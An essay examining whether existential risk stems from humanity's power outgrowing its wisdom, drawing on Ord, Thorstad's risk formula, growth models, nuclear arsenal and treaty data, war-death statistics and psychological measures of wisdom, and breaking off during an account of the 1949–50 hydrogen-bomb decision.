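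There is a case for applying Fricker's stricter test to existential risk. A market stops producing good results when the incentives change, and future technologies will change them in ways nobody can foresee. A treaty covers only the weapons its drafters thought of. To keep its risk low for thousands of centuries, humanity needs a general tendency to notice new dangers and hold back from them, which is roughly what people mean by prudence in a person. This is the best argument for Ord's reading, because the other remedies deal with dangers one at a time.

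### Humanity as an adolescent

Ord's list of civilisational virtues includes prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. A prudent humanity would protect its long-term future, a patient one would give up quick gains for larger ones later, and a self-disciplined one would keep to the limits it set itself. Compassion and stewardship cover its treatment of animals and the environment. Sandberg connects gratitude with past generations and fairness with future ones.

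The first few virtues on the list are those that Ord's adolescent lacks. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, Ord (2020) compares a four-year election cycle to four hours of a person's life. By that comparison, even visionaries who think three elections ahead are planning for about half a day. Four hours is an overestimate, since four years come to a little under three hours on the scale that makes humanity sixteen. Humanity also has no equivalent of the parent who might stop a teenager from planning this way.

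But a teenager who takes a stupid risk has to live with the injury later, whereas a politician who ignores the year 2500 will not be alive then. Her neglect may be selfish or unfair, but it isn't imprudent from her own point of view. What looks like self-control in humanity as a whole can therefore require people to make sacrifices for others. Sandberg notices this tension, giving the example that leaving coal in the ground for later generations may make the living worse off. The tension also explains why Ord needs fairness and compassion on his list as well as prudence. A humanity with those virtues would have to persuade its present members to accept losses for people they will never meet, or build institutions that make them do so.

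### Whether humanity is an agent at all

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) admits that "humanity is not a coherent agent." People disagree about what to do, compete with one another and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He replies that this is true of every collective agent, yet people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

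This is a good defence of the idea that humanity has interests. It is less convincing about agency, since a newborn baby has interests before it can make a plan. Directors can sign a contract for a company, and a government can sign for a country, but nobody can sign for humanity. Sandberg grants much of this. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because its institutions can reflect on a problem but have too little control over what states do. He thinks humanity is slowly gaining this control as discussion and coordination spread across the world.

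The opposite objection comes from theories of history that treat humanity like a gas. Each molecule moves in its own way, but the pressure follows a simple law. On this view, the species follows laws of economics or sociology whatever individuals decide, so it would make no more sense to praise or blame humanity than to praise or blame a gas. Sandberg answers with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. New ideas start with individuals, they are as unpredictable as the discoveries that Deutsch discusses, and some of them change the whole world. For example, the monetary system that governments set up at Bretton Woods in 1944 depended on who attended one conference and what happened there.

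So humanity's behaviour isn't fixed in advance, but nobody is in charge of it yet. Calling such a group imprudent is a little like calling a crowd foolish for blocking the exit of a burning theatre, when each person may be behaving sensibly and the useful remedy is wider doors. Kemp also objects that blaming "humanity" includes people who had no say. But Ord doesn't need a strong claim about collective minds. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, he allows readers to treat civilisational virtues simply as "a useful way of diagnosing" weaknesses and finding remedies. To use them this way, we have to be able to say how much danger each weakness causes, and how much of that danger would disappear if humanity acquired the corresponding virtue.

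### Thorstad's formula

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) doubts that growing wisdom would remove enough of the danger. Many philosophers believe that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because humanity's future could be so long. Thorstad's main argument is that the first belief undermines the second. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity will last only about four more centuries on average. Surviving this century would only expose it to the next century's dangers. In his simplest model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life.

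Reducing the risk is worth much more if humanity is in a time of perils that will end. Thorstad then gives the value of an action that reduces this century's risk as

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

Here *v* is the value of one century of human life, *r* is the risk per century during the time of perils, and *N* is the number of centuries it lasts. The action cuts the risk by the fraction *f*, in the first century only. V_SAFE, the value of the future after the time of perils, equals *v* times (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the post-peril risk. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, V_SAFE is worth 999 centuries.

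The first part of the formula is humanity's gain during the time of perils, which is never more than a tenth of a century if *f* is 10 per cent. The second part is its gain afterwards. Suppose that *r* is 20 per cent and the time of perils lasts two centuries. Without the action, the chance of surviving it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If the action cuts the first century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, the chance rises to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. Multiplying the extra 1.6 percentage points by a future worth 999 centuries gives a gain of about 16 centuries.

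If the time of perils lasts twenty centuries instead, humanity has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of getting through, and the action raises this by about 0.03 percentage points. Its total value is then about 0.4 of a century. Thorstad's results for other cases, again in centuries of human life, show the same pattern:

| Post-peril risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
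|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Someone who thinks the risk is high now can therefore claim that reducing it is enormously valuable only if the time of perils is short *and* the later risk is tiny. A drop from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is two-hundredfold. Thorstad examines wisdom, economic growth and the settlement of space as possible causes of such a drop.

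His argument does not challenge the part of the diagnosis that says humanity might be in danger because it lacks wisdom and might never acquire any. Sagan warned that people would destroy themselves if they went on gaining only power, and he did not promise that they would gain wisdom too. But Ord's remedy depends on wisdom being able to reduce the risk a great deal, and fairly soon. The table gives a much lower value if humanity needs ten centuries to mature than if it needs two.

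### How much unity would help

Thorstad calls the appeal to wisdom "thin on details" because Sagan and Ord say little about what becoming wise involves, why we should expect it, or how it would bring a quick and lasting fall in risk. The criticism is fair. Ord does say that humanity must learn to manage dangerous technologies and then make commitments that keep the risk down ("We get it low, and we keep it low"), but he doesn't explain how to do either. Thorstad also considers Bostrom's remark that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century. He finds such progress plausible but too modest to end the time of perils.

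Thorstad then tries to supply the missing details by examining two of Ord's virtues. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single nation cares mainly about its own people. Thorstad reasons that a nation with 5 per cent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect if it joined a united humanity, so unity could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to decision-makers. He considers this gain substantial but orders of magnitude too small.

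The factor is too low for most of the countries that matter. Thorstad writes that many nations have at least 5 per cent of the world's people, but only India and China do. The factor should be about 24 for the United States, more than 50 for Russia and about 300 for North Korea. This correction helps Ord's argument a little, though the largest powers probably cause most of the risk.

A more serious problem is that the calculation measures how much decision-makers care about the risk, which need not match how far the risk falls. In the earlier example of two rival states, multiplying the importance they gave the catastrophe by a little over 2.5 stopped both from building and removed the whole danger, but with other numbers, multiplying it by twenty might change nothing.

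Unity also removes rivalry, which Thorstad's factor leaves out. A single government of both states would build neither weapon, because any prize one state won would come at the other's expense, leaving the government with no overall gain. The risk would fall from 4 per cent to zero even if the new government cared no more about each citizen's life than the old ones did.

That result depends on rivalry having caused all the risk. If rivalry caused 90 per cent of a 20 per cent risk, unity would still leave 2 per cent. Unity alone would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent only if rivalry caused 99.5 per cent of it, and accidents, fanatics and honest mistakes surely cause more than the other 0.5 per cent. A united government could also misjudge a technology it wanted for good reasons, and it would have no cautious neighbour to learn from. Thorstad's conclusion about unity therefore seems right, although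 the factor of twenty is a poor argument for it.

Thorstad concedes that several virtues together might be enough. If unity cut the risk to a tenth, and other virtues cut the remainder to a twentieth, the risk would fall by a factor of 200. Nobody has shown that virtues would reduce the risk this much, and their effects may overlap, since a patient humanity and a prudent one would take many of the same precautions. But it is a mistake to reject the whole list because no single virtue on it is enough.

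### How much patience would help

Governments neglect the future partly because politicians face elections every few years and unborn people have no vote. Thorstad notes that some countries have tried to correct this with commissioners for future generations or citizens' assemblies, and that these have helped a little with climate change. But he can't see how a largely impatient population could collectively become patient enough to make great sacrifices for people in the far future. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

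This is a strong objection if only the far future can justify the sacrifices. But on the pessimists' own figures, people alive today are in great danger too. A risk of 20 per cent per century is about 0.22 per cent per year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that amounts to about 760,000 American deaths a year on average. When American agencies assess regulations, they commonly value preventing one death at around 10 million dollars. Removing the risk would be worth more than 7 trillion dollars a year to living Americans alone, about a quarter of their country's economic output, even if they did not care about the year 2500 at all.

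Governments spend far less than that, and a lack of concern for distant generations can't be the only reason. They may not believe the estimate, or may think they can't reduce the risk alone. Some may be too impatient to prepare even for the next decade, and commissioners and longer terms of office could plausibly reduce that impatience.

Patience matters more after the time of perils. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, the same calculation gives about 3,400 American deaths a year, and removing the risk would be worth about 34 billion dollars. That is still a lot of money, but a government could easily spend it on something more visible. The case for reducing the risk further would then rest mainly on the thousands of centuries to come, and Thorstad's doubts about voters would apply fully.

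### Rendall's reply

Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects to projecting a constant extinction risk far into the future. At the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent per year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first estimate plausible but not the second.

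His main reason is a distinction he takes from Owen Cotton-Barratt between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some state of affairs does. For example, countries might use nuclear weapons in any year that they have them. A transition risk arises when humanity passes from one condition to another. The first superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over. Some feared technologies may also turn out to be impossible, and that is a fact people discover once, rather than a risk they face again every century.

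Rendall thinks it reasonable to assume a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benevolent AI in control of everything, the settlement of space, or an unforeseen development. Even a 5 per cent chance has a large effect in Thorstad's formula. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two centuries, and a 95 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16,000 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, so its expected value is about 800 centuries.

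The average depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which is a guess. If the risk fell only to 0.1 per cent, the same 5 per cent chance would give an average of about 0.9 of a century. So Rendall shows that a person need not be confident the time of perils will end, but the possible safe future has to be *very* safe.

Rendall's reply does not support Ord's account of how that future would come about. An AI that took control might make humanity safe while leaving it as impatient as before. Thorstad doubts that space settlement would help much with man-made dangers in the next few centuries, since he expects an engineered disease or a hostile AI to reach Mars as well. But if either of Rendall's possibilities did work, the time of perils would end without humanity becoming any wiser.

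### Safety as something richer societies buy

Economists have proposed another way for the risk to fall while people stay much as they are. In the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that people may be living in a time of perils because they are rich enough to have built dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. In the version that Thorstad discusses, an economy produces consumption goods, *C*, and safety goods, *H*, and the risk in each period is

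δ C^ε / H^β

The constant δ sets the general level of danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety goods lower it. For example, if ε is 1 and β is ½, a society that doubles its consumption must quadruple its output of safety goods to keep the risk constant. Leopold Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of conditions the best policy shifts enough workers and research into safety to push the risk towards zero. The risk first rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also looked for it in pollution.

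As people grow richer, they become more willing to give up consumption for safety, because further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. An example simpler than the model itself shows the size of the effect. Let a society's well-being be 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is its consumption, and let extinction count as 0. When *c* is 2, the society would give up a tenth of its consumption only to avoid a risk of at least 11 per cent. When *c* is 20, it would do so to avoid a risk of at least 0.6 per cent. A tenfold increase in consumption therefore makes survival about nineteen times as important relative to consumption, which is nearly the same as Thorstad's factor for unity. That increase would take about 116 years at 2 per cent growth a year. The result depends on the formula for well-being, though, and if well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, the factor is only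 about 4.

Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. Most pessimists worry about engineered diseases and hostile AI, which come from technology rather than from how much people consume. Safety research can also create danger. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it, and since large asteroids rarely threaten the planet, the device might well increase the risk. In the newer version of the model, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) partly address the first doubt by describing a risk that rises and then falls with the level of technology.

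The remaining doubt concerns the assumption that society divides its resources in the best possible way. In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the willingness to pay for safety to "a planner", who chooses for society as a whole. But safety benefits the whole world, so each country would like the others to pay for it. Thorstad therefore expects countries to spend too little, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell themselves make an exception for sufficiently extreme failures of policy.

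That planner already has several of Ord's virtues. It acts as one party, weighs everyone's losses and carries out its own plans. So the model shows that a humanity with enough unity and self-discipline could become safe by getting richer, without becoming more patient or compassionate. It doesn't show this for a divided humanity, because a country with 4 per cent of the world's people would count only about 4 per cent of the loss when deciding how much to spend.

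### The charge of emptiness

A critic can object that explaining existential risk by a lack of civilisational wisdom is circular. If wisdom means whatever would prevent a catastrophe, then it is true by definition that humanity is in danger because it lacks wisdom, and we learn nothing from the explanation. It would fit any outcome, because we would judge whether humanity had enough wisdom only by whether a catastrophe happened. Molière mocked this kind of explanation through a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

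The definitions are open to this complaint. Ord's uses the word "wise", so a reader must already know which decisions are wise. Sandberg tentatively defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired trait that "produces good outcomes or is good in itself", and under the first half of this definition, any acquired trait that happened to keep humanity alive would be a virtue. The definition would not distinguish a humanity that avoided nuclear war through good judgement from one that avoided it through luck, although Sagan mentioned luck and prudence separately when he explained why some civilisations perish.

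Sandberg's discussion of peace suggests a better approach. A totalitarian world might be peaceful, and so might one in which every country fears destruction. He doesn't think either would have the virtue of peace, which requires people to settle their conflicts without violence. That virtue is a matter of how a civilisation behaves, and an observer can check it without waiting to see whether a war breaks out.

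The other virtues need descriptions of the same kind. Patience might be measured by the share of a government's budget that goes to benefits its present voters won't live to see. Prudence might be measured by how often a government acts on its own risk assessments, and self-discipline by how often it keeps a treaty when it would benefit from breaking it. These measures are crude, and people would argue about them, but someone could record them before knowing the outcome.

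The diagnosis would then be testable. Among states or laboratories with equally dangerous technology, those with higher scores should have fewer serious accidents and near misses. If they had just as many, that would count against the diagnosis. It could also be compared with the growth model, which predicts that spending on safety rises with income even if people become no more patient. The diagnosis predicts that equally rich countries will spend different amounts, depending on their patience and prudence.

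Such tests would have to use states, companies and laboratories because there is only one humanity, and a trait that protects a laboratory might not protect a species. Near misses are also hard to count fairly. A careful air force records every mishandled warhead, while a careless one may not notice its mistakes, so the careful one could easily look more dangerous.

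## Whether wisdom has lagged behind power

The diagnosis compares two rates of growth, so testing it against history requires measuring both. Power and wisdom have no common unit, so the best anyone can do is track separate indicators of each, such as megatons for power and treaties for wisdom. The trends depend a good deal on which indicators one picks.

### Measuring power

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1961, sixteen years later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 million tons, more than 3,000 times as powerful. Nobody has exploded a larger one since. As missiles became more accurate, armed forces needed less explosive force to destroy a target and switched to smaller warheads. Measured by combined yield, the power of the American arsenal peaked around 1960 at roughly 20,000 megatons and has mostly shrunk since, falling by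 almost nine-tenths by the mid-1990s.

The number of warheads peaked later. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, their running count for the Federation of American Scientists, put the peak at about 70,300 in 1986. At the start of 2026 nine countries had roughly 12,187, a fall of 83 per cent. Kristensen and colleagues warn against comparing today's total with that of the 1950s, because present forces are "vastly more capable." The United States also stores some 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has taken apart. Because power is an ability, a country that keeps the cores and the engineers keeps much of its power.

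In biology, by contrast, far more people can now afford work that only a few well-funded laboratories could do before, because made-to-order genes have become much cheaper. Around 2000, companies charged roughly 10 dollars for each letter of DNA. By the late 2010s some charged less than 10 cents, which brought the price of a 1,500-letter gene down from about 15,000 dollars to under 150. Vaccine developers buy the same service, so the lower price adds to the power to protect as well as to destroy.

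Yield and warhead numbers measure how much destruction a few governments can cause, and both are far below their peaks. The price of DNA is a better measure of how many people have access to a powerful tool, and access has spread quickly. Sagan and Ord use "power" for both destructive capacity and breadth of access.

### Warheads, treaties and a very small office

Long-run data on wisdom are even harder to find. The 2022 forecasting tournament, for instance, was a single exercise, so it cannot show whether foresight has improved, but there are better historical records of coordination.

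The fall in the number of warheads could count as a loss of power or a gain in wisdom, but counting it as both would count one event twice when measuring the gap between them. It is mixed evidence of wisdom. Officials like to credit arms control agreements, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, and both sides had less reason to keep the weapons. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago.

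The number of usable nuclear weapons is rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. The number rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China accounts for much of the growth. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites an American estimate that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to a little over 600.

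Arms control treaties have fared worse than warhead totals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits informally. The offer was for one year and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, did not include verification. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that the two arsenals had no legally binding limits for the first time in many decades, and that the two countries were not actively negotiating new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* was slightly more hopeful, citing reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.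 In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that Russia still said it would keep to the central limits for the near future.

The treaty's lapse does not force either side to build more weapons, and the greater loss for coordination is probably information. In 2023 the United States and Russia stopped publishing the data that the treaty required. Britain stopped giving figures for its operational weapons in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. Measured by verified limits on nuclear weapons, coordination grew from the 1970s to the 1990s and has since declined. This fits Ord's word "falteringly" better than the picture of wisdom advancing slowly while power pulls ahead. Nuclear weapons are only one field, however, and governments have done much better at controlling the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

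Spending on protection is a rough indicator of prudence, one of Ord's civilisational virtues. His example in *The Precipice* is the Biological Weapons Convention, which in 2020 had four employees and a yearly budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Its members have spent several years discussing how to strengthen it. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that their working group finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026 with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision.

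The outcome, however, looks better than the budget suggests. In an earlier report, CBW Events (2026) acknowledges that the convention has no formal verification and no real institution behind it, but notes that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, as many commentators had feared they would. The secret Soviet programme is a large exception. Still, judging humanity's prudence by the budget gives a gloomier answer than judging it by the number of countries with biological weapons, and the idea of prudence doesn't settle which answer is right.

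### Whether people have become less violent

War deaths are the obvious way to test the reading that blames bad motives. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. Western Europeans now murder one another at less than a tenth of the medieval rate, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. He credits stronger states, trade, literacy and the spread of reasoning, among other causes. If he is right, people's motives or self-control improved over the same centuries as their weapons.

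Pinker counts deaths as a share of the world's population, which makes a large difference for the oldest wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) collects estimates for 565 conflicts since the year 1. The table shows four of these estimates, along with the number of deaths the same share would have represented in 2015, when 7.2 billion people were alive by the paper's figures.

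| Conflict | Deaths | Share of world population | Equivalent in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 18.8% | 1,350 million |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 390 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

On this scale, the Second World War ranks below China's An Lushan rebellion. But the rebellion's estimated toll is based partly on a drop in the tax census, and the count may have fallen because many of the officials who compiled it had gone. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be ten times smaller. They also object that historians bundle decades of separate fighting under one name, which makes old wars look larger.

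The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, makes a different objection, that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen more deadly. World population has grown so much in two centuries that dividing by it will nearly always show a decline, even if wars themselves have not changed. Pinker's method does suit existential risk in one respect, since extinction means the death of the whole population, whatever its size. The method measures how close a war came to killing everyone, but not whether the people who fought it were any wiser.

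Whichever count one uses, a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so a long period without one may be luck. A town can go sixty years without a great flood even though the river is as dangerous as ever. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in how often large wars have broken out over the last 500 years. They also estimate that the true average death toll of a war is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are rare and most haven't happened yet.

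The economist Michael Spagat answers that any extrapolation from past wars will predict more huge wars. He says this leaves out the main question of whether the world has changed in a way that makes the past a poor guide. Answering that question requires comparing the periods before and after the supposed change.

Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. About a quarter of them were large, which he defined as killing at least 26,625 people in battle. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940. He then simulated histories in which the danger of war never changes, and 62 per cent of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real post-war peace. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically convincing.

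His 62 per cent covers a quiet period anywhere in a simulated history, whereas Pinker's argument concerns one particular period. If large wars had come at random at their average rate for the whole record (24 in 181 years), the chance of five or fewer between 1940 and 2003 would have been about 15 per cent. That is too high to establish a change, but it slightly favours Pinker, since exactly five large wars are a little over twice as likely at the lower post-war rate as at the long-run average. Even this comparison overstates the support for Pinker, because the lower rate was calculated from the same five wars and the count begins just after the start of the deadliest war on record.

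The political scientist Bear Braumoeller drew a bleaker conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found no long-term decline in war over two centuries under any of several definitions of "decline", although states did start fewer conflicts after the Cold War. He calculated that once a war has killed 1,000 combatants, it has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as deadly to combatants as the First World War. If states fight 50 wars in the next century, the chance that at least one kills more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle is about 13 per cent, which implies a chance of about 0.28 per cent for each war. He thought wars escalate because leaders hate to lose and each further step can look reasonable when they take it.

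Some statistics count against the pessimistic view. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) looked for shifts in the pattern of deaths without choosing any dates beforehand, and found them in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. This is evidence for a real change after the world wars, though the first half of the twentieth century may have been unusually violent and the second half a return to normal.

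Whether the risk of dying in battle has fallen is disputed, but the absence of a rise may matter more to the claim that power has outpaced wisdom. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examines that risk from 1816 to 2007 and finds no decline in the untransformed data, but no increase either. Over the same period, armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs. If power had simply grown faster than wisdom, and if battle deaths reflected the gap, the risk should have risen.

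A fall in deaths need not come from better motives. In *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2023) finds in three datasets that richer countries suffer and inflict fewer battle deaths, even though they are far better at killing. He argues that modern wealth comes from skills and capital, so conquering land is no longer profitable. Rich countries prefer to buy what they once would have seized, and they fight mostly over other countries' policies, which usually kills fewer people. Development, he writes, "does not make countries more virtuous." But he thinks rich countries are likely to fight especially bloody wars over something both sides consider fundamental, as in the world wars. Most of the existential risk from war comes from such disputes. Fear of nuclear weapons may also have helped keep the peace, in which case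 the low death toll would be partly a result of the power that worries Sagan.

### Wisdom as psychologists measure it

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom directly. In July 2019 a group met in Toronto to agree on what they were measuring, which led to a paper headed by Igor Grossmann, *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). It describes wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving." Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. A wise person in this sense knows the limits of her knowledge, looks at a problem from several people's points of view, tries to balance their interests, and adapts to the situation. The moral part concerns what she uses these skills for, so a swindler is not wise, however well he understands his victims' point of view.

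Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, illustrate the difference between wisdom and intelligence with a letter to an advice columnist from a woman who wants her husband to stop showing political clips to every guest. An intelligent person might collect the best evidence against him and win the argument, while a wise one would recognize how little she knows about his reasons, remember that his enthusiasm may pass after the election, and look for an arrangement that suits him and the guests. Grossmann and Brienza report that scores for wise reasoning correlate only weakly with scores on intelligence tests. Much like Sagan, they also claim that gains in intelligence and power need wisdom to balance them.

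Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Nobody seems to have built a comparable record for wisdom by giving the same test to samples of the same society over several decades. Some studies follow individuals instead. Grossmann and Brienza cite one that tracked Americans for 20 years and found that a wise outlook predicted a rise in life satisfaction, and *Longitudinal Association Between Mindfulness and Wisdom* follows young adults. Such studies can show how a person changes with age, but not whether thirty-year-olds reason more wisely now than thirty-year-olds did in 1950.

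The existing tests might not settle that question even with a longer record. *How to measure wisdom* compares four of them on the same people and finds that scores fell slightly with age on one test, rose slightly on another (though the rise was barely significant), and showed no clear relation to age on the other two. A trend across generations could therefore depend on which test researchers used. Researchers could also use historical documents. Since the 1970s, political psychologists have scored leaders' letters and speeches for a related quality, the ability to recognise several sides of an issue and connect them. But even a long series of these scores would describe only what politicians chose to put on paper.

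Psychological measurement neither supports nor contradicts Ord's statement that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". A society's average score may also not matter much. Grossmann and Brienza report that wise reasoning varies at least as much within one person from day to day as it does between people. They mention King Solomon, who was famous for his judgement but managed his private life badly. A government may need its leader to reason well on one particular night, and her average over the year is a poor predictor of whether she will. The psychological definition also leaves out coordination almost entirely, so two heads of government with excellent scores could still be stuck in an arms race.

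### From a wider gap to a higher risk

Even a properly measured gap between power and wisdom that grew every year would not necessarily mean that the risk was growing. Cirillo and Taleb build their statistics on the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive. Once a weapon can kill everybody, a stronger one adds nothing to the possible loss. But the number of ways to cause the catastrophe and the number of people able to do it can still grow.

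An example with invented numbers shows how these kinds of growth differ. Ten parties each own a weapon that can end humanity, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it in any year. Then wisdom improves enough to halve each party's chance, while power grows a hundredfold, either because the weapons become 100 times as strong or because 100 times as many parties own one.

| | Strength of each weapon | Parties | Each party's yearly chance | Risk per year |
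|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Weapons grow stronger | 100 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Weapons spread | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 39% |

Power outgrows wisdom by the same factor in the last two rows, but the risk halves in one and rises almost fortyfold in the other. A single figure for the gap would not show this difference.

Today's nuclear arsenals may still be small enough that more or larger warheads could make the outcome of a war worse. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at only about 1 in 1,000, because he expects that some people would survive and rebuild. The reductions in arsenals since 1986 may well have improved the survivors' chances.

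The gap between power and wisdom can mislead in other ways. Power includes the ability to make vaccines and deflect asteroids, so it may outgrow wisdom in ways that make people safer. An apparent gain in wisdom can also be dangerous. If two rivals each cut their forces to fifty missiles in silos that the other could destroy in one strike, there would be fewer warheads, but each side would have a new reason to shoot first.

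A steady risk can also be alarming. At 1 per cent per year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity already faces such a risk can call for more wisdom without claiming that the gap between power and wisdom is widening. But the diagnosis is that the danger exists *because* power grew faster than wisdom, and that claim depends on the trend.

Showing that a widening gap raises the risk requires separate figures for access and restraint. If the number of parties with access grows by 7 per cent a year, it doubles in about ten years, so each party's chance of causing a catastrophe must halve in that time to keep the total risk constant. For nuclear weapons, the number of parties is known. There were four nuclear states in 1963, when President Kennedy feared there would be fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, which is growth of about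 1.3 per cent a year. Each government would have had to become only slightly safer each year to offset that growth.

It is harder to find out whether they did. Near misses are probably the best evidence here too, though they are hard to count. The link between the gap and the risk would be most convincing if serious incidents rose when weapons spread under unchanged safeguards, and fell again when the safeguards improved. If access grew tenfold under the same safeguards and incidents did not rise, that would count against the link.

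Biology comes closest to such a test, because far more people can work with dangerous organisms now than in 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, yet biological weapons have not spread widely. Perhaps very few of these people want to use such weapons, or perhaps the weapons are still too hard to make. If they are still too hard to make, cheaper DNA and better equipment should lead to more attempts and more successes.

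## What was missing in five historical cases

Records of a particular occasion can sometimes show which kind of wisdom people lacked, whereas long-run trends cannot. One test is to take a case, supply one missing element (knowledge, foresight, coordination or good motives), hold everything else fixed, and ask whether the outcome would probably have changed. Supplying coordination here means giving the parties a way to make an agreement and check that the others keep it. Supplying the agreement itself would make coordination the right answer by definition. For a case that ended well, the test can run in reverse, by removing something people had.

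Nobody can rerun history, so each answer is a judgement that an informed reader could dispute. The answers are most reliable when the participants wrote down their reasons at the time, or when a later event resembled the imagined change.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The American Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that the weapon would have some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs. None of the eight members present endorsed the effort. The same report recommended more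 work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

Six of the eight wrote that the United States should never build the Super, because a bomb with no inherent limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide." The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a test and the United States could retaliate against a violator with the atomic bombs it already had.

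The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the bomb. Its 1949 memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, warned that two rival programmes would intensify the arms race in a new way, and said that the Russians could probably build the weapon in about the same time as the Americans. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the bomb if that failed.

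Truman appointed a committee of three to advise him. A history on the Oxford University Press blog reports that he had already made up his mind when he met them on 31 January 1950, and that the meeting lasted seven minutes. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In early March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

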